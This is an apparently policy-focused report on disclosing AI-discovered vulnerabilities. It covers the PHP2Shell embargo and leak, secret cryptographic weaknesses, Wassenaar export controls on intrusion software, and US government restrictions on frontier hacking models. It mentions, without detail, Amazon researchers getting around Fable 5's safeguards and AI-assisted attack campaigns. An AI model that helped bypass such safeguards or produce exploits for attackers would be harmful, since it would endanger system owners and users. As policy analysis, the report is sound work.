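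The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, dates the first signs of this problem to 2024 in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In what the foundation called "a structural failure", work on a fix repeatedly stalled because every option had drawbacks, the security team decided by consensus, and nobody had shown a working attack.

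AI-assisted audits restarted work on the problem. PHP had joined Patch the Planet, the OpenAI program that gave open-source projects access to the company's restricted models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). Calif, a security firm, began an audit under the program on July 30 and reported a working attack on August 11. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz followed on August 24. The case is one of the better pieces of evidence for restricted release. The maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years, and a working exploit made them treat it as urgent.

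The fix needed an embargo because the PHP project publishes only source code. Barnes (2026) reports in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that the fix had to go through Debian, Red Hat and others who package PHP for users. The team lacked contacts at some large cloud hosts, so OpenAI and Wiz approached those hosts. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare also got notice, so that they could block attacks on sites that hadn't patched. By the end, close to 100 vendors had been notified.

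The secret got out a few days before the planned release on October 22. On October 20, a user of the Hacker News forum posted the flaws' identifiers and said that the flaws allowed attackers to take over servers, but later deleted the post (Poireault (2026), *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The user said afterwards that they hadn't known about the embargo (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake. Copies circulated after Calif deleted it, and the foundation blamed the video for speeding up work on exploits (Greig (2026), *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

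The PHP team moved the release to 14:00 UTC on October 21. Chainguard, which supplies ready-to-run software packages, published fixed versions at 07:41 that morning. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other security vendors had confirmed real attacks, that disclosure guidelines allow early release in such cases, and that anyone could download the fixed versions. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing. Barnes sided with the foundation because somebody is always probing and the early release gave attackers a fix to study while most users had nothing to install.

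Amazon's records support Lorenc a little, because they show that at least a few attackers were already trying to use the flaw. Amazon's researchers, whom Tsai (2026) quotes in *PHP2Shell*, run decoy servers to attract attackers. One decoy recorded an attempt on October 17, and others recorded several more from 02:00 UTC on October 21, nearly six hours before Chainguard acted. But Amazon couldn't tell whether these exploits would have worked on real systems, and the foundation had found none that did, so on that evidence Chainguard should have waited.

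Lorenc's account of how Chainguard learned of the flaw is more worrying than the broken embargo, because it suggests that leaking just the name of the affected program may now give away almost as much as leaking the report. He says one of the original researchers told the company on October 16 that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the problem itself by giving a frontier AI model a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. It got the full details only the next day.

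### What the attackers did

Many organizations, including banks in Japan, took their sites down as a precaution. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending that Wednesday working out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the fix. These operators were outside the group given advance notice, and the group's secrecy left them unprepared.

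The mass attack that many expected did not come. Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reported on October 22 that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses sending attacks in the first five days. By the weekend, new addresses were appearing at a steady rate of about 130 a day, whereas a spreading attack would have added more each day than the day before.

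A decoy server run by a researcher at Perplexity, an AI company, recorded the first confirmed successful attack around October 24. Dream, a security firm, then found that an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign had used PHP2Shell together with a second flaw to take full control of 25 servers, some of them in a network affiliated with the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes what seems to be the same campaign and reports 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries.

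In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) credits both the embargo, which "largely held", and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. An attack depends on memory being in a particular state, and on a busy server other visitors' requests keep changing it. Luck probably mattered more than the embargo. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch, often because they run versions that PHP no longer supports. If the embargo had been the main protection, attackers should have broken into many of those systems soon after it ended. Firewall rules protected some of them, but surely not all.

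Nobody could have known this on October 21, so taking a bank offline for a day was a sensible precaution. The fix also turned out to be incomplete. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported on November 19 that the project had repaired it along with other critical flaws.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says they made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards,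 which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

On December 2, before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their own switch. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. It too saw no immediate threat. This gives the companies' account some independent support, though it came from another government among the few informed.

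Investors had to guess what was broken, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply. The statement didn't say whether the findings affected the kind of digital signature Bitcoin uses to prove ownership. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026). Anyone who knew the details beforehand could have profited greatly by betting on the fall. There is no evidence that anybody did, but a company that holds such information should bar its staff from trading on it.

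The case for withholding the names is strong. A patch for PHP takes minutes to install, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years because it's built into bank cards, factory equipment and many old programs. If the companies had named an algorithm, attackers could have started work on it long before most users could replace it. Anthropic has been more open when less was at stake. On November 30, it published a new attack on certain problems in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack did not break the US standards.

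Outsiders also know what to do this time, since the advice to switch is public. But an organization with thousands of systems can't tell which to replace first. If the weakness affects encryption rather than, say, signatures, delay may also expose messages, because a spy agency could record them today and read them once it finds the same method.

The details may not stay secret for long. Two companies have already found weaknesses separately, and a third might well do the same now that it knows there is something to find. "Cryptography" is a far vaguer hint than "PHP", but only a modest number of algorithms protect most internet traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI have given no date for publishing the details. They could at least commit to a date for naming the algorithms people should replace first. The joint statement also required two competitors to coordinate what they told the public, and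 antitrust law governs when competitors may do that.

### How large a circle, and for how long

An embargo can fail because a member leaks or because an outsider finds the flaw independently. Suppose each of n members has a chance r of leaking on any given day, and outsiders have a chance f of finding the flaw. Over d days, the probability that the secret gets out is roughly

1 − e^(−(r × n + f) × d).

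The numbers below are invented. Each member has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking each day. Outsiders have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw each day in the "slow" case and a 1 in 50 chance in the "fast" case, which represents a world where many people search with good AI models.

| Members | Days | Secret gets out, slow rediscovery | Secret gets out, fast rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 4% | 27% |
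| 100 | 14 | 14% | 34% |
| 20 | 70 | 19% | 79% |
| 100 | 70 | 54% | 88% |

When outsiders are slow to rediscover a flaw, expanding the circle from 20 members to 100 more than triples the risk over two weeks. When rediscovery is fast, the same expansion raises the risk by only about a quarter, because the main danger comes from people who were never in the circle. By speeding up rediscovery, AI weakens the argument for leaving people out and strengthens the argument for finishing quickly. The model understates the risk of large circles in one way, since a careless new member is more likely to leak than a careful old one. Meltdown's organizers could hope to keep a secret for seven months, but it would be reckless to plan on that for a software flaw today.

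Each new member should also bring enough protection to justify the added risk. Adding Debian protects everyone who runs it, while adding a bank mostly protects the bank. The linux-distros criteria are good by this measure. Cloudflare and Akamai were rightly given early notice of Heartbleed, but the distributors should have received it sooner. A firewall company can be a particularly useful member because it can protect customers who have never heard of the flaw. CrowdSec, for example, had a rule in place against PHP2Shell almost four hours before the official fix.

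A small cloud host that competes with Amazon can fairly complain about being left out of the advance notice. Including it may not protect many more people, but it may lose customers to a rival that was ready on the first day. The organizers can reduce that harm by giving every host the fix at the same time, even if they told only a few about the flaw in advance, and by announcing the release date beforehand so that small teams can have staff ready. The PHP team announced a time the day before, after the leak forced it to act. It could have announced one earlier without naming PHP, but such a vague warning might not have persuaded anyone to keep Wednesday free.

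## The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

An embargo works only if people in different countries can quickly send each other the details of a flaw. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on export rules that, read literally, required a license for many of those messages. The members were trying to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, 41 at the time, that coordinate their export controls on weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. As Hinck explains in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018), it isn't a treaty and cannot bind its members. They update a common list by consensus each December, and each government then puts the changes into its own law. A company that wants to export a listed item needs a license from its government.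 The members include the United States, Russia and nearly every EU country. China and Israel are not members, although Israeli law adopts the list automatically.

### Why governments wanted the controls

During the Arab Spring, the uprisings that spread through the Middle East and North Africa from late 2010, it emerged that governments there were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. Human rights groups sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya, which activists said had enabled torture. Privacy International, a British campaign group, pressed its government to restrict such sales. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the other Wassenaar members to add two kinds of technology to the control list: systems that monitor internet traffic across a whole network, and tools connected with "intrusion software".

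There is a good case for controlling these sales. Many large states can build some spyware themselves, but most states depend entirely on private companies for it, according to SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies the arms trade. A few exporting governments can therefore refuse licenses and deny a police force something it couldn't easily replace. The victims also have few other protections, because the buyer is often their own government. SIPRI notes that some of the best-documented cases of surveillance tools contributing to unlawful detention and torture involved spyware.

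### What the control covered

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security...*, set out the definition of intrusion software and criticized it in detail. The definition has two conditions. First, the software is specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. Second, it extracts or changes data, or alters the normal path of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside. Most exploits meet both conditions.

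The 2013 control did not apply to intrusion software itself. It applied to two things one step removed:

- systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software
- "technology", which in export law includes technical information, for developing intrusion software

With police spyware, the program hidden on a suspect's phone is intrusion software, and the controlled item is the console that officers use to install and run it. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they wanted to curb the trade in such systems without stopping researchers from exchanging exploits.

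Suppose a German security tester finds a flaw in a router made by a Japanese company. She has an exploit, some notes on how she built it, and the penetration-testing program she used to launch it. The table shows what she could send to Japan without a license, on a literal reading of the Wassenaar text before and after its 2017 revision.

| What she sends | 2013 text | 2017 text |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit alone | No license | No license |
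| Her notes, to the router's maker so that it can fix the flaw | License | No license |
| Her notes, to a fellow researcher with no part in fixing it | License | License |
| The program that delivers exploits | License | License |
| Her notes, published for everyone to read | No license | No license |

Perversely, the 2013 text let the tester publish her notes to the whole world without a license, because export controls generally exempt public information, but required her to get one before sending them privately to the company that could fix the flaw. Full disclosure would therefore have been easier for her than coordinated disclosure.

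Bratus and colleagues objected that the definition described a technique and ignored its purpose. They wrote that altering a program's normal path is as basic to software engineering as sawing is to carpentry. Microsoft's Detours library does this so that engineers can monitor and repair running programs. BlackICE, an early personal firewall, used the same technique to install itself on Windows. The definition exempted debuggers and a few other tools by name, but it did not exempt many others that defenders need.

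They were also worried about automatic exploit generation, in which a program looks for flaws and writes exploits to show which ones need fixing first. The word "generate" in the controls clearly covered that research. Automatic exploit generation is also a fair description of what Mythos Preview does.

As an alternative, they proposed controlling software that secretly sends data out of a computer without informed permission from the user or administrator. This definition would have described spyware much better. But it wouldn't have covered a tool that only breaks in, so a spyware company might have avoided the control by selling the break-in tool and the data-gathering tool separately.

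The digital rights group Access Now disagreed that the 2013 text was so broad. After reviewing sales brochures and technical documents, it concluded that the controls reached only a narrow set of systems marketed for intelligence work. An official could reasonably have read them that way, since the words "specially designed" leave room for judgment. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in a history of the debate, found many such ambiguities. Researchers had to guess how each of 41 governments would resolve them.

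### The American proposal of 2015

The US government interpreted the controls about as broadly as it could. On May 20, 2015, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its plan, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), in the Federal Register. BIS wrote that the controlled items included penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Exporters would need a license for every country except Canada. BIS would presumptively deny a license for any item that had or supported zero-day exploits or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence. This rule was especially awkward because a good penetration-testing program can launch any exploit the tester loads into it, including a zero-day exploit.

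BIS would have favorably reviewed applications for sales to American companies' foreign subsidiaries, to commercial partners in closely allied countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Applicants would have had to hand over the source code of the controlled functions if asked.

BIS asked companies whether the rule would harm their legitimate research, and received almost 300 comments. It later wrote in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) that commenters mainly complained that the entries were too broad and inaccurate, that licensing would heavily burden legitimate business, and that the control on technology could cripple research. Hinck writes that an American might have needed a license to share an exploit with a foreign colleague, even one at the next desk. Bratus (2015) wrote that the rule would directly affect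 his university research, and that it was still as broad and ambiguous after BIS tried to clarify it.

BIS withdrew the proposal. In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker promised to seek removal of the intrusion software controls. The other members had already put the controls into law, and that December they refused even to narrow them.

### Effects on research

The best-known casualty was Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into phones. Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative bought the flaws that contestants demonstrated and passed the details to the phones' makers at once. In September 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from the November contest in Tokyo. SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement* quotes the company's explanation that getting import and export licenses in real time was too complex.

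Threatpost reported that HP had spent more than a million dollars on legal advice about Wassenaar. HP's Jewel Timpe would not confirm the figure, but the conference organizer, Dragos Ruiu, insisted it was "not a joke". Both said Canada's version of the rules was much clearer than Japan's, and HP had sponsored a similar contest in Vancouver that spring. Canada and Japan were applying the same Wassenaar text, so much of the trouble came from how each government implemented it.

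The damage to the contest was temporary. Ruiu's *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* (2015) called the contest the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording, but he planned to go ahead with other backers. *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 returns to Tokyo* (2017) announced another contest there by the Zero Day Initiative itself, with registration closing in October, before Wassenaar members had agreed to any exemptions.

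Other evidence is more anecdotal. The German blog RCE Security described a student who left technical details out of his published dissertation because he couldn't tell whether the rules covered them. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who advised the American negotiators, told CyberScoop that uncertainty had led to "self-censorship" even in the United States, where the controls weren't in force (*The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest language is making security researchers very happy*).

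Moussouris also argued in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, an article for The Hill, that export paperwork could have delayed the response to the WannaCry ransomware by days or weeks. Such a delay would have been disastrous, but she gave no example of anyone who waited for a license, even though every Wassenaar member except the United States already had the controls when WannaCry struck in 2017. Responders either fell outside their countries' rules or ignored them.

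This is weak evidence that the controls severely hampered security research, but it probably understates the harm, because a researcher who decides not to report a flaw leaves no record. The HP case is the most informative because the company had excellent lawyers and still couldn't find a workable way to comply.

### The 2017 exemptions and the American rule

The American negotiators went back in 2017 with technical experts and examples of how defenders work. In December, the members agreed to three changes. They replaced "operation" and "communication" with the narrower phrase "command and control", and they excluded tools that only provide software updates. Most importantly, they exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

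The definitions of both terms depend on the recipient. A researcher can discuss a vulnerability with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, if the purpose is to resolve it. Two researchers comparing exploits to learn from each other don't qualify. Moussouris told CyberScoop that arms-control officials dislike exemptions based on use because they are easy to get around. A dishonest exporter can always claim to be helping to fix something. The members accepted that risk but added a note that governments could still check compliance. Symantec, a large security company, welcomed the changes but said the definition of intrusion software was still far too broad.

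The United States took almost four more years to write its own rule. BIS published it in October 2021, put it into force in March 2022 and revised it that May. Its main feature is License Exception ACE ("Authorized Cybersecurity Exports"), which lets exporters send controlled items to most destinations without applying for a license. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explains the details, and the table gives typical cases.

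| Who receives the controlled tool | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A private company or government agency in France | No |
| A private bank, insurer or hospital in China, or an American company's subsidiary there | No |
| Another private company in China | Yes, unless the tool is for fixing a flaw or responding to an attack |
| A Chinese government agency, or someone acting for it | Yes |
| Anyone in an embargoed country, such as Iran | Yes |

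The exception never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. (Many penetration-testing products contain encryption, and older encryption rules cover those instead.)

This time BIS received only 12 comments, down from almost 300. One company objected that its staff would have to check whether a foreign researcher worked for a government before talking to them. BIS agreed that this would sometimes be necessary but kept the requirement because hostile governments could otherwise get the tools through intermediaries (Federal Register, 2022). The law firm Steptoe (2021) complained that the rule burdened nearly everyone who did important security work to restrict a "small sliver" of activity. That is fair, but the burden was far lighter than in 2015, and the drop in comments suggests that most of the industry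 could accept it.

### What happened to the spyware companies

Losing some research might have been acceptable if the controls had stopped repressive governments from getting spyware, but the record in Europe is discouraging.

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold software for taking over phones and computers. According to Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*, Italy made the company apply for a license for every export in 2014, after the group wrote to the Italian authorities about customers such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Sudan. The company warned through friends in the government and the security agencies that this requirement could destroy it.

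The EU's version of the Wassenaar controls took effect in January 2015. That April, Italy replaced Hacking Team's individual export authorizations with a single "global" one. It covered 46 countries, including Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, according to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked*. So the company could export more freely after the new controls took effect than just before.

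In the summer of 2015, somebody broke into Hacking Team's network and published its files, including a list of its customers. Italy did not revoke the company's license until the end of March 2016, soon after Giulio Regeni, an Italian student, was tortured and murdered in Cairo. Many people suspected a connection. An Italian official told parliament that political conditions had changed in some destination countries, according to a translated news report, *Hacking Team* (2016). After that, the company could still apply for individual licenses and sell freely inside the EU.

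The wider figures show that European governments rarely refused exports. The Correspondent's *How European spy technology falls into the wrong hands* counted at least 317 permits for surveillance technology exports over about three years, and 14 refusals. Nearly a third of the permits were for countries that the watchdog Freedom House rates "not free". For 2024, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives 293 authorizations and 13 denials. In each period, governments refused about 4% of the cases they decided.

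Licensing may prevent some exports even if the refusal rate is low, because companies may not apply when they expect a refusal. The figures also cover much more than spyware. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that only 18 of the 320 applications in 2024 were for intrusion software, while 233 were for systems that intercept telephone and internet traffic.

Outsiders can't properly judge the licensing because they can't tell which technology went to which country. Under guidelines from 2024, EU governments report the types of technology and the destinations separately. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these items that figures combining the two might reveal commercial secrets, according to Quartz (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) argues that the EU is failing to prevent exports to governments that abuse human rights. In 2021, the EU also gained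 the power to control surveillance exports that aren't on any list, but SIPRI found that governments had made little use of it.

SIPRI is more positive overall and says export controls and sanctions have together produced "significant results". The Hacking Team case partly supports this view. Italy's licensing system allowed it to restrict the company in 2016 and gave human rights groups an official decision to campaign against. But Italy used that power inconsistently and very late.

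### Who could live with the rules

In 2015, BIS estimated that its general license application took 58 minutes to complete. Finding out whether a license was necessary and waiting for a decision were larger burdens, and they affected some exporters more than others.

Let F be the yearly cost of legal advice, n the number of times a year that someone shares controlled material abroad, and a the cost of each application. Each exchange then costs

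F/n + a.

If the fixed annual cost F were $50,000 and the cost per exchange a were $500 (both invented figures), a company with 1,000 exchanges a year would pay $550 for each, and a small firm with 10 would pay $5,500 for each. An independent researcher who reports one flaw a year would pay $50,500, and so would stay silent, publish the flaw or risk breaking the law.

Multinational teams had a different problem. Six people in six countries responding to the same attack form 30 pairs of sender and recipient, and each pair might need permission from the sender's government. A broad license could cover many of these exchanges, but only if the team knew its members in advance, and teams responding to a new attack often don't.

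Large companies therefore did better than individuals, though HP's withdrawal shows that spending more couldn't speed up the process. HP lost a marketing event, the contestants lost their chance of winning its prize money, and phone makers lost a convenient source of vulnerability reports. Bratus and colleagues predicted, without market data, that the controls would protect established firms from smaller rivals. This is plausible, since BIS planned in 2015 to favor American companies' subsidiaries and later did favor them under ACE.

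Hacking Team's gain matters more for AI access. Its connections helped it win better terms from the officials who were supposed to restrain it, which is a clear case of regulatory capture.

### Lessons for AI access rules

A government that licenses spyware has to judge the buyer before the sale, because afterwards the buyer has a copy. When Italy revoked Hacking Team's license, customers kept the software they already had. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch what customers do with it and cut them off the same day, which makes rules based on use much more practical. If an exported tool may be used only to fix flaws, compliance depends mostly on the buyer's honesty, but an AI developer can check a customer's requests against that rule. The check is imperfect because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. The developer also can't take back an exploit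 that a customer has already saved, or withdraw a stolen or open-weight model.

For similar reasons, the existing controls fit AI models badly. Under BIS guidance, running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, even if the client is abroad. By that reasoning, a foreign customer who sends requests to a model on an American server hasn't received the model either. In June 2026, the US government nonetheless used an export-control order to suspend access to Anthropic's models. A general-purpose model probably isn't "specially designed" to generate exploits, but one tuned for security work, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber, might be. And because American export rules generally exempt published software, a developer might need a license to send a specialized model privately to a hospital's security contractor abroad but not to post it for everyone to download, the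 same absurdity the German tester faced with her notes.

The need to consult defenders before writing the rules does apply to restricted AI releases. The Wassenaar countries took four years to add exemptions that any incident responder could have suggested at the start. OpenAI made a similar mistake when its filters blocked honest security work, but it began correcting this much sooner, with Trusted Access. A developer can fix its own rules more easily than governments can amend export controls, but it can also tighten them quietly. BIS invited public comment on its 2015 proposal, although the law didn't require it to, and later answered the main objections in print, whereas Anthropic simply removed its list of grounds for refusal from a web page.

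Another lesson is that restrictions work only while what they restrict is hard to get elsewhere. Wassenaar's members could at least hope to slow the spyware trade, because most buyers depended on a few companies. But an American or European license requirement does little to restrain an Israeli or Chinese supplier. The limits on Mythos Preview likewise did little once Moonshot had published a comparable model. An access rule should therefore have a set date for reviewing whether it still keeps anything from attackers, so that it doesn't go on burdening defenders when it no longer does.

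The totals of licenses and refusals in the European statistics don't show whether a government is approving sales to the wrong customers. Anthropic and OpenAI could avoid this problem by reporting how many organizations applied to each tier, from which countries and industries, and how many they refused and why, with small groups combined to protect applicants' identities. They would have to keep those categories together in the same table. Otherwise, as with the European statistics, outsiders couldn't tell which kinds of organizations were getting which level of access.

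## The US government's role in choosing who gets access

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their strongest hacking models. In June, the US government began taking part in those decisions. It first invited developers to choose partners together with federal agencies, and ten days later it issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

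### The executive order

President Trump signed the invitation, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. The order required several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

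The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which developers ask the government whether a new model is above the threshold. If it is, the developer gives federal agencies access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner. The developer and the government then select the partners together.

There are good reasons to keep the test secret, since attackers could learn from its tasks and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. It's harder to see why the threshold has to be secret. The government could say publicly that a model is covered if it can, for example, write working exploits for up-to-date browsers, without giving away the test. But the order doesn't define a covered model at all, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, so a small developer may have to ask whether its model qualifies.

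A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. If attackers would catch up by the same date regardless of the wait, each day of waiting shortens the partners' head start by a day. The table shows how much of the head start, which AISI estimates at 4 to 7 months, each waiting period would use up, counting a month as 30 days.

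| Government-only access | Share of a 4-month head start | Share of a 7-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 7% |
| 30 days | 25% | 14% |
| 90 days | 75% | 43% |

During these weeks, agencies can look for flaws in their own systems and the developer can finish its safety tests. But private companies make most of the software that needs fixing, and they would have to wait. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it might prefer to keep a useful flaw to itself. The order calls for limits on how agencies use the models but doesn't define them.

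The most promising part of the order is a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury. It is supposed to stop teams from scanning the same code, check which flaws are real, and decide which patches are most urgent. Glasswing needed more of this kind of work. The order also directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer choosing its own customers has less reason to serve these organizations. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and that holding so much sensitive information in federal systems could attract attackers.

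The order states that it doesn't authorize any mandatory license for releasing AI models. Just Security argued that Trump couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute anyway, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company that officials leave out can't use it to sue them.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprinted its account. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, with civil and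 criminal penalties for not complying. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Export law doesn't treat permanent residents as foreign, so an engineer on a work visa at a Chicago bank would have lost access, while a colleague with a green card could have kept it. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said customers could still use its other models.

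According to the headline of IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, 200 firms quietly kept their access. That can't be true of Mythos 5, because Anthropic suspended it for all users. The firms may have kept the older Mythos Preview, which the order didn't mention.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's view that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws Fable 5 had found for Amazon, and every model tested could demonstrate an attack on the one flaw Fable 5 had shown how to exploit.

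If that is correct, the order prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. Officials had to decide quickly, without knowing whether a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one. A pause of a few days would have been reasonable, but the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, which seems too long for a finding that officials could have checked by running the same requests on older models.

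### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. This is much faster than writing a general rule. The letter cited two legal grounds, one allowing interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and the other allowing controls on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

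The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But Commerce had never used those grounds to require a license for every foreigner in every country.

A more basic problem is that BIS hadn't previously counted remote use of software as an export, a view it set out in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Members of Congress have also proposed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have that power. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law does treat this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". But a person who asks Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the model's parameters or code.

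Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that Commerce might reply that access amounts to release, because a foreign developer can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train a new model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. But the rules don't count giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. Treating possible distillation more strictly would be odd, particularly when the user is a bank employee who wants help with a spreadsheet.

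Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The Commerce Department lifted it a week later, so the court may never rule on the question.

### Who got access back

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reported that it was unclear which companies would be on it. Anthropic described them as organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. That criterion is reasonable, but a power company left off the list couldn't tell why. Lutnick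 also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new filter blocks over 99% of attempts to use the method Amazon found, though it also blocks more harmless requests. Government researchers tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong.

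Many Glasswing partners still had to wait for Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the government to expand access to more domestic and international partners, although it no longer needed a license to give them the model. This is some of the best evidence that government approval mattered even when the law didn't require it.

### Voluntary cooperation after June

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26. It said the government had asked for the limit and knew who the partners were. It also said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

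The center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the program is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from the right. Both are probably right about those weeks, because a company that could lose its main product overnight is in a poor position to refuse a request.

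On July 14, the White House launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate finding, checking and fixing flaws in critical infrastructure. Three days later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding, instead of the labs, which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve AI releases by private companies.

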